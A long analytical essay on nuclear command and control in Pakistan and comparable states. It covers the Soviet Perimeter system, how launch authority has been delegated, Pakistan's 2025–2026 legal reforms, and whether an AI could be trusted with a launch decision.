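A launcher that has left its garrison and hidden does not have to fire before the enemy's missiles land, so a state with almost no warning gains more from survivable forces than from fast decisions. Even an attack that destroyed nine-tenths of Pakistan's warheads would leave about 17, and an Indian leader would have to expect some of them to reach Indian cities. Automatic launch from the garrisons would save only the weapons that were assembled, mounted and ready when the alarm came, and a false alarm would also trigger it.

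Putting weapons at sea would hide them better. Pakistan has tested the Babur-3, a submarine-launched cruise missile with a range of about 450 kilometres, though accounts differ on whether it is in service. In his ThePrint article, Anubhav Shankar Goswami argues that Pakistan would probably put the missile on ordinary diesel-electric submarines, so an Indian crew hunting a conventional boat might unknowingly attack part of Pakistan's nuclear force. Pakistan might then fear losing its second strike and again feel pressure to fire early.

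Goswami also objects to Zakaria's picture of South Asia as uniquely short of time. NATO and the Warsaw Pact faced each other across Europe with nuclear missiles that could arrive within minutes, and American military analysts were studying short-warning attacks there by 1979. He is right, but Europe is not a very comforting precedent. In the late 1950s, as Mian recounts, the United States feared a surprise attack and responded by loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft and missiles in Europe and keeping them ready to launch within minutes. Concern about who could get access to those weapons then led to coded locks. The United States put these weapons on high alert even though it also had forces an ocean away, and Pakistan has no distant territory to fall back on.

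Better surveillance is the more serious objection to relying on hidden launchers. Michael Horowitz doubts that AI will easily expose mobile missiles, partly because an attacker would have to search a large country. But Pakistan is long and narrow, and Mian notes that it has few places to hide its weapons. In 2003 Mian and colleagues calculated that continuous coverage of the 1,100 kilometres between Karachi and Islamabad would take about 100 satellites like Ikonos, a commercial imaging satellite launched in 1999. India could not have deployed that many at the time. Satellites have become much cheaper since, and software can now search images far faster than analysts can.

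An attacker would still have to track the launchers as they move. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes after the last photograph could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. If a new image arrives every three minutes, the radius falls to 2 kilometres and the area to about 13 square kilometres. Pakistan could respond by using decoys and tunnels and by moving launchers in bad weather, but if it came to believe that India could follow its launchers this closely, hiding them would no longer give its leaders much more time to decide. They would again have to choose between firing early and risking the loss of the weapons, and automatic launch would look more attractive than it does today.

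Hidden launchers also don't protect leaders who expect to die in the first strike. The Nur Khan air base is in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that would have to send the launch order, and 45 seconds' warning of a missile isn't enough time to reach a bunker. A Pakistani leader with a well-hidden arsenal could still want someone or something else to be able to give the order.

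## What states have done when they feared losing the chance to decide

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each prepared for an attack that would leave no leader able to order retaliation. American presidents arranged for military commanders to act in their place, British prime ministers chose submarine captains, and Soviet leaders chose officers in a bunker full of machinery. The claim that leaders keep the launch decision has to be consistent with these three cases.

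### American commanders

Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, as Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of their paper on the Estonia experiments. According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), commanders could order nuclear retaliation if, for example, they lost contact with the national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and Blair presumed they still existed when he wrote. He added that the military held every code needed to order an all-out attack, so a commander in that position would not have needed anything from the president.

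The ability to fire extended even further down the chain of command. Narang notes that American short-range weapons in Europe had few physical controls until coded locks arrived in the 1960s. Bomber crews on airborne alert could have dropped their bombs, and submarine crews could have fired after losing contact with Washington. The United States relied on procedure and discipline to stop them from acting without permission. It accepted the risk because it thought the Soviet threat was so severe that the weapons had to be usable even if the command system failed.

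So if Washington could not be reached, a general would have decided whether to launch. This arrangement, which presidents of both parties maintained for decades, is an exception to the claim that political leaders keep final authority. But the presidents gave the decision to a person, who could have doubted the evidence or refused to act on it.

### Letters to British captains

A British Trident crew can fire without a code from London, so written instructions are enough to tell a captain what to do if an attack destroys the government. A new prime minister writes these instructions in a "letter of last resort" for each of the four missile submarines, where it is kept in a safe. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so the public has never learned what any of them said.

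In the letter, a prime minister can order retaliation, forbid it, put the submarine under an ally's command or leave the decision to the captain. This choice determines how much the letter delegates. If it orders or forbids a strike, the prime minister has made the decision, and the captain judges only whether the conditions for opening the letter have been met. If it tells the captain to use his own judgement, the whole decision is his. The two highest rungs of the ladder of delegation differ in the same way.

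The captain can also spend hours or days finding out whether Britain still has a government. Neither an American general with missiles on the way nor a Soviet officer in a bunker under attack could count on having that much time.

### The Soviet plan to wait

Soviet leaders at first had special units keep nuclear warheads in storage, so the first ballistic missiles stood on duty without them. In the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union deployed silo missiles that could stay ready for long periods, and their crews took custody of armed weapons. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, pieced together this history from memoirs, interviews and a few documents in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025).

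At about that time a government commission had to settle a dispute between rival missile designers over how the Soviet Union would fight a nuclear war. Soviet planners considered launch on warning but chose to ride out an attack and then retaliate. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. The Soviet Union also had no radars far beyond its borders, so even with satellites its leaders would have had too little time to decide before the warheads landed. In the early 1980s it began preparing to fire during an attack, but only after the first explosions.

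Podvig's account is hard to reconcile with Blair's timetable, in which Russian missiles leave their silos before the American warheads arrive. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system could technically have launched on warning, but he thinks this was never the main plan.

One Soviet document assumed that about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack and could destroy 80 targets in the United States. But someone would still have to give the order. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Soviet system, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear a strike on themselves in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe.

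### How Perimeter works

Strictly speaking, Perimeter is only one of several channels for sending the Soviet launch order, but most writers use the name, or "Dead Hand", for the whole arrangement. It works in six steps:

1. After an early-warning alarm, a duty officer connects the leaders on a secure network. Podvig believes the call has to include the head of state, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command" from terminals in their briefcases. In peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. The preliminary command removes that block but doesn't tell anyone to fire.
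2. Sensors that measure radiation, ground tremors and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on home soil, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.
3. If the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks whether it still has a link to the leadership. If it does, the leaders decide, and they may choose not to retaliate. Podvig thinks they might have treated a single explosion as an accident.
4. If the link is dead, authority passes to officers in a protected command post.
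5. On the officers' order, rockets take off carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads. Blair writes that they fly for about 30 minutes and broadcast the launch order to the missile fields below.
6. Surviving silo missiles fire when they receive the order, without any action by their crews.

On 13 November 1984, the Soviet Union tested the last two steps with two missiles that flew 40 minutes apart. American intelligence watched the test and at first saw nothing unusual. Blair later learned from people who had designed and run the system that the first missile, fired from the Kapustin Yar test site, was a command rocket. It relayed a launch order to the second, a heavy missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew from its silo to a target area in Kamchatka.

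In an American launch, crews turn the keys. The Soviet Perimeter system can bypass the crews, so a few officers in one bunker could launch most of the surviving force, and no one below them could refuse. Soviet designers automated much of the launch process, but mainly the steps after the decision.

The Soviets also had a safety argument for Perimeter. Thompson (2009) explains that if radar picked up an ominous but unclear signal, the leaders could turn Perimeter on and wait. If the signal turned out to be a false alarm, such as a flock of geese, the system would stand down. Colonel Valery Yarynich, one of the officers who developed Perimeter, told Thompson that its purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake". It is much easier to confirm an explosion at home than a distant launch, and a leader who is sure of retaliation even after his own death loses less by waiting.

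The argument depends on what leaders do with the extra time. Podvig says the threshold for sending the preliminary command is not prohibitively high, because the command isn't a launch order. Leaders might therefore send it on weak evidence, and sending it would remove one of the physical barriers to a launch.

### Was Perimeter ever fully automatic?

Blair wrote in 1993 that the system would launch thousands of warheads "automatically" if the top commanders were dead. He described a small team carrying out "certain mechanical procedures" and machines doing the rest. Khodorkovsky (2026), an exiled Kremlin critic, writes in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* that Yarynich, Blair's source, later made clear that people in the protected command post had the final decision. A column on Yarynich in West Hawaii Today (2012) calls the system "partially automatic". All of these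 accounts put people in the bunker, but they differ on whether those people would decide anything or only carry out a procedure.

The best evidence that Perimeter was not fully automated is a memo from 1985, the year the system entered service. Its author, Oleg Belyakov, ran the Communist Party department that supervised the defence industry. He complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would activate in a crisis after notifying the adversary. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), Podvig's blog, published the passage. Belyakov would hardly have asked for such a system if Perimeter had already worked that way.

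The memo shows that one senior Soviet official wanted full automation and thought his colleagues were neglecting it. The story is sometimes told as if Soviet leaders had considered the idea and rejected it, but the memo isn't evidence of that. Podvig reasonably reads it as a sign that the leadership didn't support automation. But the memo gives no reasons, and leaders may have feared an accident, disliked losing control or had other things to do.

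Podvig's own wording has also changed. In 2006 he wrote that the Soviet Union never built the automatic system, and he told a reader in the comments that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) says that the automatic capability existed in the 1980s but that the Soviet Union did not operate the system in that mode. In both versions people remained in charge, but in the later one the Soviet Union kept a person in the last step by choice, not because it lacked a machine that could replace him.

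Belyakov's plan would have changed more than who would make the launch decision. Leaders would normally send the preliminary command only after a warning of attack, but Podvig presumes that under the automatic plan they would have sent it at the start of a crisis. A system armed for a two-week crisis is exposed to error 672 times as long as one armed for half an hour.

### The bunker in the Urals

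*Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (Danwatch, 2026) raised the question again in September 2026. The Danish outlet had collected Russian military purchasing records for Kosvinsky Kamen, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. Between 2018 and 2024 the military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the bunker and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. This is consistent with President Putin's call to officials in 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today" (The Moscow Times, 2020).

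Podvig accepts that Russia upgraded the bunker but rejects the word "reactivated", because Russia never switched the system off. A chronology of the site, published in translation by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), supports him. It records that an order for a real missile launch passed through the mountain in February 2000. But it dates the unit's combat duty only from 2017, so the bunker has probably become more important even though the system is old.

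Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped to develop Perimeter, has written in a newspaper for missile veterans that the system can now work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In the automated mode, Khodorkovsky explains, a person makes the final decision. In the automatic mode, the leadership would still have to switch the system on, but a launch could then follow without another human decision. The upgrade is real, but Khalin was writing about what the equipment can do, and nobody has shown that Russia has ever used the automatic mode.

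Podvig thinks the modes differ little in a bunker like this one, because an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does the same job as a wire from the light to the lock. Podvig worries more about the start of the process, where people and computers assess the warning data and leaders send the preliminary command.

He is right about the start, as one incident illustrates. The Rocket Forces command center once sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognized the error. A machine that followed the rules would also have raised readiness.

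But an officer in the bunker might catch a mistake that a fully automatic system would miss. Suppose a single nuclear weapon exploded in Moscow, by accident or because a third country had fired it. The explosion would trip the sensors and might also kill the leadership and cut the links, so one event could satisfy both of Perimeter's conditions. Neither condition depends on who caused the explosion. An officer with a working radio might learn that no other city had been hit and try to find out what had happened. Podvig acknowledges in his 2025 paper that outsiders don't know how much autonomy the officers have, so it is unclear how free this officer would be to wait.

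### Narang's question of when

These arrangements can be ordered by when leaders hand over the physical ability to fire. Vipin Narang argues that every state must do this at some point, and he distinguishes four moments at which it happens.

The United States delegated control of its nuclear weapons in peacetime during the Cold War. Britain does so today, and France probably does too. Narang thinks these states could delegate because they trusted their procedures and their people. A state might also delegate because it feared its command system would not survive a first attack, though he doubts that any state delegates for that reason today.

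Other states hand control of their weapons to officers early in a crisis. He puts North Korea in this group, along with Pakistan, whose short-range weapons would have to be usable before an Indian advance reached them. Control in these states could go from very tight to very loose from one week to the next, and officers with little practice in handling nuclear weapons would suddenly have them.

South Africa in the 1980s and Israel in the 1970s might have given their militaries control of nuclear weapons in the middle of a war, since they meant the weapons mainly to bring in American help. South Africa kept its six bombs in pieces and planned to reveal or test one if it was losing. Narang writes that Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, ordered some movement of nuclear forces during the 1973 war so that Washington would notice. In cases like these, though, the military might never receive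 a usable weapon.

China hands over control of its nuclear weapons later than other states do. Its leaders would probably give their forces the ability to fire only together with the order to fire. Those forces reportedly practise assembling and releasing weapons as they would after a nuclear strike on China.

The timeline is useful for judging automation because it separates who receives the ability to fire from when they receive it. A machine that received it only after nuclear explosions at home would have little time to cause an accidental war, but the same machine would be much more dangerous if a nervous government armed it at the first sign of a crisis. Narang's argument doesn't show that states will let machines decide, though. A leader who hands over usable weapons can still forbid anyone to fire them without his order, and people can obey or break that rule. An automatic launch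 system can't be armed but forbidden to fire without an order, because it fires whenever its conditions are met.

### Preference or old technology?

The three governments that feared losing the chance to decide put weapons in submarines, in the air or on mobile launchers. The Soviet Union also hardened its silos so that missiles could launch even after a warhead had hit a neighboring silo. All three built backup ways to send orders, including airborne command posts and radio antennas buried deep in rock. Any authority to launch that they delegated went to people rather than machines.

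Soviet engineers already had all the parts to automate Perimeter's last step, in which a machine would have had to register explosions, detect a dead line and close a circuit. Poor technology is therefore not a good explanation for keeping a person there. The same engineers let machines transmit the order and fire the missiles. They were also very worried about unauthorised launches. A former official told Podvig that the designers wanted such a launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

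There is also a little evidence of how Soviet leaders felt. Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he had to push a launch button in a 1972 exercise, according to interviews with former officials in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Virtually all of those officials also said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. Soviet leaders expected an attack and had most of an automatic system in place, but they still left the last step to an officer.

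But the old machines could only apply a rule. They could not have distinguished an accident in Moscow from the start of a war, which may be why the Soviet Union wanted an officer involved. If so, leaders might remove him once they believed that an AI could do this better than he could. The record is as consistent with Soviet designers automating the jobs they trusted machines to do as it is with a lasting wish to keep a human in charge.

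Three cases are also very few, and they are not independent, because two of the governments were close allies and all three were planning for the same war. Each had submarines or a large arsenal that could survive a first strike, which made it easier to wait. The history is therefore least informative about small, exposed arsenals, whose owners have the strongest reason to automate. Narang thinks it would "not be irrational" for Kim Jong Un to set up a dead hand, and North Korea's 2022 law already calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command. None of these arrangements has been tested in a nuclear war, so nobody knows whether the general, the captain or the officer in the bunker would have fired.

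Secrecy makes it even harder to be sure that no state has gone further. Perimeter had been in service for more than eight years when Blair described it in The New York Times. If Khalin is right about the two modes, Russia could switch between them without building anything a satellite could see.

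## Who holds launch authority in Pakistan and in states like it

Pakistani law gives the launch decision to a committee that the prime minister chairs. Army officers store the weapons, plan their use and probably hold the codes. Since November 2025 the army chief has also commanded the navy and the air force, and he recommends which general heads the new National Strategic Command. Pakistan's rulers may well keep the launch decision from AI, but those rulers may not be the civilians named in the law.

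### The National Command Authority

Pervez Musharraf, the general who then ruled Pakistan, announced the National Command Authority (NCA) in February 2000. In 2007, as president, he issued an ordinance that made the president its chairman and the prime minister its vice-chairman, according to Dawn's *President to head Command Authority* (2007). After he lost power, President Asif Ali Zardari handed the chair to the prime minister, and parliament confirmed the change in the National Command Authority Act of 2010.

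The Act put the ministers for foreign affairs, defence, finance and the interior on the committee, along with four senior officers. In *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2019), Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier and former director of arms control affairs at the NCA's secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), describes two NCA committees. One oversees the development of weapons. The other approves the options for responding to an attack and controls the deployment and use of nuclear forces in a crisis or war.

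An army lieutenant general heads the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), which has a staff of more than 100 officers. SPD guards the warheads in storage, writes the operational plans, controls the movement of nuclear forces and passes on the National Command Authority's orders. Khan writes that the 2010 Act made SPD and the joint headquarters above it "the de jure and de facto authority on all nuclear matters", acting on the prime minister's behalf.

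According to The News International's *Hope India knows what NCA means*, the Act also lets the prime minister delegate any of the NCA's powers to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee and the head of SPD, after consulting the NCA and within limits that he sets. They may pass those powers on to any employee. Read literally, this covers the power to order a launch, so a Pakistani prime minister could lawfully pre-delegate nuclear use. Pakistan has not published any such delegation.

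Pakistan keeps the physical controls secret. Khan thinks the warheads probably have codes built in, which SPD would release once the NCA had authorised the weapons' use, and that two or three people would have to act together to fire a weapon. If he is right, the prime minister would need the officers' help to launch. They might be able to launch without him, so his power to refuse would depend on their obedience.

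### The 27th Amendment

The Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) rewrote the constitution's article on military command in four ways that matter here:

- The army chief is now also Chief of Defence Forces (CDF).
- The post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee no longer exists. Its holder had supervised SPD and had operational control of all three services' nuclear forces.
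- The prime minister appoints a commander of the National Strategic Command, who must come from the army, on the CDF's recommendation.
- A five-star officer keeps his rank and uniform for life. Parliament can remove him only by the procedure for impeaching a president, and he has a president's lifelong immunity from criminal prosecution.

The amendment does not mention nuclear weapons or who may order their use. It also keeps the clause in *The Constitution of Pakistan* that gives the federal government control of the armed forces.

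Field Marshal Asim Munir is both Chief of Defence Forces (CDF) and a five-star officer, so the powers of his post and rank are easy to confuse. The amendment ties the two-thirds majority needed for removal to the five-star rank, although LEAP Pakistan's legal summary, *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025*, ties it to the post of CDF. A later CDF with four stars wouldn't have this protection, and a field marshal whose command ended would keep his rank but depend on the government for new duties.

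Nine months later, Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* changed the nuclear law. It replaced the chairman of the Joint Chiefs with the CDF throughout the 2010 Act and made the strategic commander a member of the NCA. The prime minister still chairs the NCA, and civilians still outnumber officers five to four.

ABSCO's *Monthly Legal Update* (2026), from a Pakistani law firm, presents this as a change in the NCA's composition, but the two laws read together also now allow the prime minister to delegate the NCA's powers directly to the army chief. The army chief also gains a say over who runs SPD. According to The Asian Defence's *Pakistani President Pushed Away from NCA’s Chairmanship* (2010), a blog post on the original Act, the prime minister appoints SPD's head on the recommendation of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The CDF has now taken over the chairman's role.

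Parliament passed a second law on the same day. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026) gives the CDF "operational command and control" of the armed forces and makes him responsible to the federal government. It overrides any other law inconsistent with it. The 2010 Act gives the NCA "complete command and control" over nuclear technologies and systems, so a lawyer for the CDF could argue that the newer law governs the forces that would fire the weapons. But the new law doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and its statement of reasons is about joint operations and the 2025 conflict with India. Parliament is also unlikely to have meant to cancel the prime minister's authority, since it amended the NCA Act that same day and left him as chair.

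The same Act lets the CDF retire or discharge members of the armed forces, except those appointed under the constitution's article on military command. That exception covers the navy and air force chiefs and the strategic commander. It apparently doesn't cover the head of SPD, who is normally a serving lieutenant general. The strategic commander has a different reason to keep the CDF happy. The Express Tribune reported that he serves for three years and can get another three on the CDF's recommendation, which nobody can challenge in court.

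Much of the commentary that describes the result as one-man control is Indian. The Indian outlet Mathrubhumi wrote that the 2026 laws lock in Munir's "dominance over the country's entire military apparatus". That is a fair reading of what the laws do to the armed forces, but they do not make Munir the only person who can authorise a nuclear launch. Pakistani critics have focused more on the courts and on the army's place in the constitution. JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025) argues that the amendment writes into law a dominance the military "already wields in practice".

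### Civilians, soldiers and machines

When Zardari gave up the chair of the National Command Authority (NCA) in 2009, Michael Krepon, a specialist on South Asia's nuclear weapons at the Stimson Center in Washington, wrote that whichever civilian leads the NCA, "the decision making power rests in uniform". He thought military votes counted for far more than civilian ones in closed meetings.

The history mostly supports him. Khan recounts that in 1993 a departing president handed all nuclear matters to the army chief, who kept them after a newly elected government took office. In 2008 Zardari, then president and nominal head of the NCA, was asked whether Pakistan would promise not to use nuclear weapons first. He replied that he was "against nuclear warfare altogether", and the military pushed back, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Nawaz Sharif's party promised in its 2013 manifesto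 to reform the NCA but did not do so after winning the election. Sharif had reason to be careful, since the army had overthrown him in 1999 on the day he tried to dismiss Musharraf as its chief.

But civilians have played some part in nuclear decisions. The decision to test nuclear weapons in 1998 followed several meetings of a cabinet committee under Sharif. Prime Minister Imran Khan called the NCA meeting during the 2019 crisis with India, although the military's spokesman was the one who used it to threaten India, saying through the press, "I hope you know what the NCA means and what it constitutes."

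There is no public record of a Pakistani prime minister and army chief disagreeing about using a nuclear weapon, so it is unclear what would happen if they did. The prime minister would depend on officers to carry out an order to launch or obey an order not to. Strictly defined, final authority is the power to approve or refuse a launch without being overridden by anyone lower in the chain of command, and it is doubtful that the prime minister has it.

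The claim that political leaders will keep the decision therefore contains two predictions about Pakistan. The first is that a person rather than a machine will decide. The army's dominance doesn't count against that, and may even support it. The second is that this person will be an elected civilian, which is much less certain. Someone who uses "political leaders" to mean whoever rules the state can accept the first prediction and take no position on the second. But citing the prime minister's chairmanship as evidence that civilians control the arsenal would be misleading.

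### Nasr and permission to fire

Pakistan introduced the short-range Nasr missile in 2011 to deter what it calls India's "Cold Start" plan, a quick conventional attack meant to end before Pakistan would use nuclear weapons. Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division for more than a decade, described an Indian force of eight or nine brigades, perhaps 32,000 to 36,000 troops, crossing the border within two to four days.

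Nasr has a range of only 60 to 70 kilometres, so its launchers would have to be near the fighting. Suppose one is hidden 20 kilometres behind the front when an Indian column breaks through and advances at 10 kilometres an hour. The column would reach the launcher in two hours. If the crew lost contact with the NCA during that time, it would have to withdraw, risk losing the weapon, or fire on instructions it already had. Foreign governments worry about the missile because the third option would be pre-delegation.

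Pakistani officials reply that the NCA will keep central control of every weapon, including short-range ones, in all conditions of war. Nuclear units have separate communications from the conventional army, and ordinary field commanders have no part in decisions about nuclear use. Kidwai assured an audience at Stanford University in 2015 that SPD had procedures for keeping control in peace, crisis and war. When President Joe Biden questioned the "cohesion" of Pakistan's nuclear security in 2022, Pakistan forcefully rejected the criticism.

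Feroz Khan reports these assurances but is less confident about a war. He sets out three options for the NCA:

1. It could send assembled weapons into the field with partial pre-delegation, while trying to keep central control. Officers holding the weapons would have standing instructions for a breakdown in communications.
2. It could send the weapons out in separate parts, for crews to assemble on orders. This would guard against accidents, but the weapons might not be ready after a surprise attack. Khan thinks Pakistan is highly unlikely to rely on this.
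3. It could leave the weapons in peacetime storage, which he considers the most stable choice but the weakest deterrent.

He expects the system to shift towards partial pre-delegation once weapons are in the field. Even his summary of the official assurances includes plans for "organized pre-delegation", so he and the officials may disagree less than they seem to. Officials can truthfully say that only the NCA authorises nuclear use even if the NCA has authorised it in advance under certain conditions.

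Launch codes wouldn't determine who could fire the weapon either, because the Strategic Plans Division would still have to decide whether to release them when the launcher left its garrison or hold them until the final order.

Nasr creates pressure to delegate to officers, but it gives Pakistan little reason to delegate to AI. The launcher already has a crew, and two hours is a long time compared with nuclear warning times. A machine that replaced the crew would have to decide whether an Indian advance was serious enough to justify using nuclear weapons first, a threshold Pakistan's leaders have avoided defining. The usual trigger for a dead hand, nuclear explosions on the country's own soil, would come too late for a weapon meant to stop tanks.

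### Would a powerful army chief hand over the decision?

Munir would give up a lot of power by handing the launch decision to a machine, and he has less need to do so than a ruler who fears his own officers. He can recommend who runs SPD and the National Strategic Command and block the careers of officers he doesn't trust. His legal protection makes him harder to remove by ordinary means, though it can't stop a coup.

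Pakistan's army has also survived the sudden loss of its leader. In 1988 the military ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, died in a plane crash with several other senior officers. The chairman of the senate became president and supervised the nuclear programme, and the new army chief continued it. A peacetime crash is much easier to recover from than a war that begins with missile strikes on the capital. Still, the handover suggests that Pakistan's generals, unlike a dictator surrounded by rivals, can expect other generals to take over from them.

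The reforms may have made that succession more fragile. Before November 2025, an enemy who killed the army chief would still have faced the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, another four-star officer with a legal role in nuclear command. One person now holds both roles. The joint headquarters are in Rawalpindi, where India hit an air base in May 2025, so a ruler there might reasonably fear that one strike could kill him, the head of SPD and the strategic commander.

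That fear could lead him to consider an automatic system, but delegation would be easier. The NCA Act already allows the prime minister to delegate powers to officers, who can delegate them further. An army chief could ask the prime minister to name a line of successors, then send some of them away from Rawalpindi in a crisis. The Act refers to delegating to employees, and a machine isn't an employee, but a determined government could get round this by treating the person who switches the machine on as the one who uses the power.

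In 2012, after testing a cruise missile, Pakistan announced its Strategic Command and Control Support System, which the military describes as "fully automated". According to the announcement, the system supports decision makers at the National Command Centre by giving them a continuous picture of the situation and letting them track a missile in flight. Nothing in the announcement indicates that the system can order a launch.

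Concentrated power probably makes automatic launch less likely in Pakistan, since an army chief who fears a strike on the leadership can turn to officers he helped choose. But it also means that fewer people could stop him if he wanted a machine to make the launch decision. The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026) reported that the cabinet approved both August 2026 laws on the same Thursday that the two houses passed them. The president signed them that day. A proposal to automate part of the nuclear system would probably be secret and might never reach parliament.

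### India's civilian council

India, Pakistan's neighbour, has a very different command structure. In January 2003 its government announced a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, which alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. An Executive Council under the national security adviser advises it and carries out its orders. Below them, a Strategic Forces Command handles the military side. Krepon noted that India had revealed much less about its arrangements than Pakistan had, and it never officially named the members of either council.

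India also promised in 2003 not to use nuclear weapons first, though it kept the option of a nuclear response to a major chemical or biological attack. If it keeps that promise, its leaders don't need to launch before an incoming missile lands. The promise allows a dead hand that launches only after nuclear explosions, but not automatic launch on warning. The 2003 announcement mentioned alternate chains of command for retaliation, which suggests that India plans to replace lost leaders with other people.

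The promise may be weaker than it was. Khan points out that Indian policymakers have hinted that they might qualify it and strike Pakistan pre-emptively. India's leaders would still have time to deliberate before a pre-emptive strike, because they would choose when to launch it. The pressure would fall mainly on Pakistan, whose leaders would have to plan for an attack that could come without warning.

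### What North Korea's law says

North Korea's law on its nuclear forces, adopted in September 2022, gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers concerning nuclear weapons". A command organisation whose members he appoints assists him. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following an operation plan decided in advance.

The law doesn't mention computers, sensors or software, although people often read this provision as describing a dead-hand machine. "Automatically" can just as well mean that officers must launch without waiting for another order, much as a contract might renew automatically even though a clerk does the paperwork. The advance plan fits this reading, since it would tell the officers what to hit. So does the command organisation, whose role is to assist Kim from the decision to its execution and which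 could continue if he were dead.

The trigger would also be hard to build into a machine. Perimeter checked for physical events, but North Korea's law refers to a command system "in danger", which could mean that bombers are on their way, a conventional missile has hit a bunker or an important communications link has failed. Someone has to judge whether the danger is real. An AI could attempt that judgement, but the law doesn't assign it to one.

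Kim may still want foreign governments to imagine that a machine would launch the retaliation. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership in a war, and the North's law is a warning that killing Kim wouldn't prevent retaliation. The threat works whether a computer or an officer would carry it out, as long as South Korea believes that one of them would. The law's wording is therefore good evidence that Kim wants to deter an attack on himself, but very weak evidence of how his forces would respond to one.

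If the law is meant literally and people, rather than a machine, would carry it out, it is still a dangerous form of pre-delegation. It covers non-nuclear attacks and calls for a fast response. An officer who hesitated might be disobeying the last order of a leader he believed dead, though he could at least find out that the leader was alive.

### Which states resemble Pakistan?

| | Pakistan | India | North Korea |
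|---|---|---|---|
| **Launch authority on paper** | NCA, chaired by the prime minister | Political Council, chaired by the prime minister | Kim Jong Un |
| **Strongest influence over nuclear use** | The army | Elected civilians | Kim Jong Un |
| **First use** | Keeps the option | Promises not to, with an exception | Keeps the option |
| **Published provision for delegation or loss of command** | Prime minister may delegate to officers | Alternate chains of command | Strike on a plan decided in advance |

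A state resembles Pakistan on the question of automatic launch if it threatens to use nuclear weapons first against a stronger conventional enemy, doubts that its leaders and weapons would survive a first strike, and lets people whom voters can't remove control its arsenal. A short distance to the enemy adds to the pressure to automate but isn't enough by itself, because India has the same short distance and much less reason to automate.

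North Korea fits that description better than any other nuclear state, but a forecast for Pakistan doesn't easily apply to it. Pakistan's generals can leave the decision to colleagues, but Kim Jong Un's power is personal and inherited, so he has a stronger motive than any of them to trust a machine with the decision after his death. Even so, people could carry out the law he has published without any such machine.

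## Whether an AI could make the decision well

An AI given the launch decision would have to recognise whether an attack was really under way, and then judge whether to launch. Whether an attack is under way is a question of fact that better sensors and software can help to answer. Whether to launch depends on what a state values and how its enemy would react, and there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states to learn from.

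### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, American command centres saw what looked like a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. It calls the usual story of a misplaced training tape a distortion. Staff were sceptical because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and the radar sites reported no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

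On 3 June 1980, a NORAD computer reported 2 submarine missiles on their way, and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. Defence Secretary Harold Brown (1980) told President Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that the satellites and radars had never registered an attack, and that staff recognised the error within two or three minutes. A Pacific Command aircraft still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, according to The Harvard Crimson's *How likely is accidental nuclear war*. The computer's routine messages showed zeros for the number of missiles, but a faulty 46-cent chip had apparently turned some of the zeros into twos, and the fault came back three days later.

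The Soviet warning that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in September 1983 showed one American missile, then four more. He noticed that there were few missiles and that radar showed nothing, and he also distrusted the satellites, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

In each case, people knew something that the alarm did not contain. A machine could have had much of that information too. Lin's view that the 1979 data would have fooled an AI holds for one that received only the combined warning data, but an AI with a separate link to each radar could have registered that the radars had detected nothing. Petrov's doubts would be harder to reproduce in a machine, because he had to question the system he was working for.

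Sometimes the sensors detected real launches, and the difficulty was interpreting them. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched two missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the estimated landing area for one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memo in the National Security Archive, officers ended their emergency conference five minutes later, after establishing that both missiles would land in Kamchatka. Brown mentioned 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, most of which duty officers quickly dismissed.

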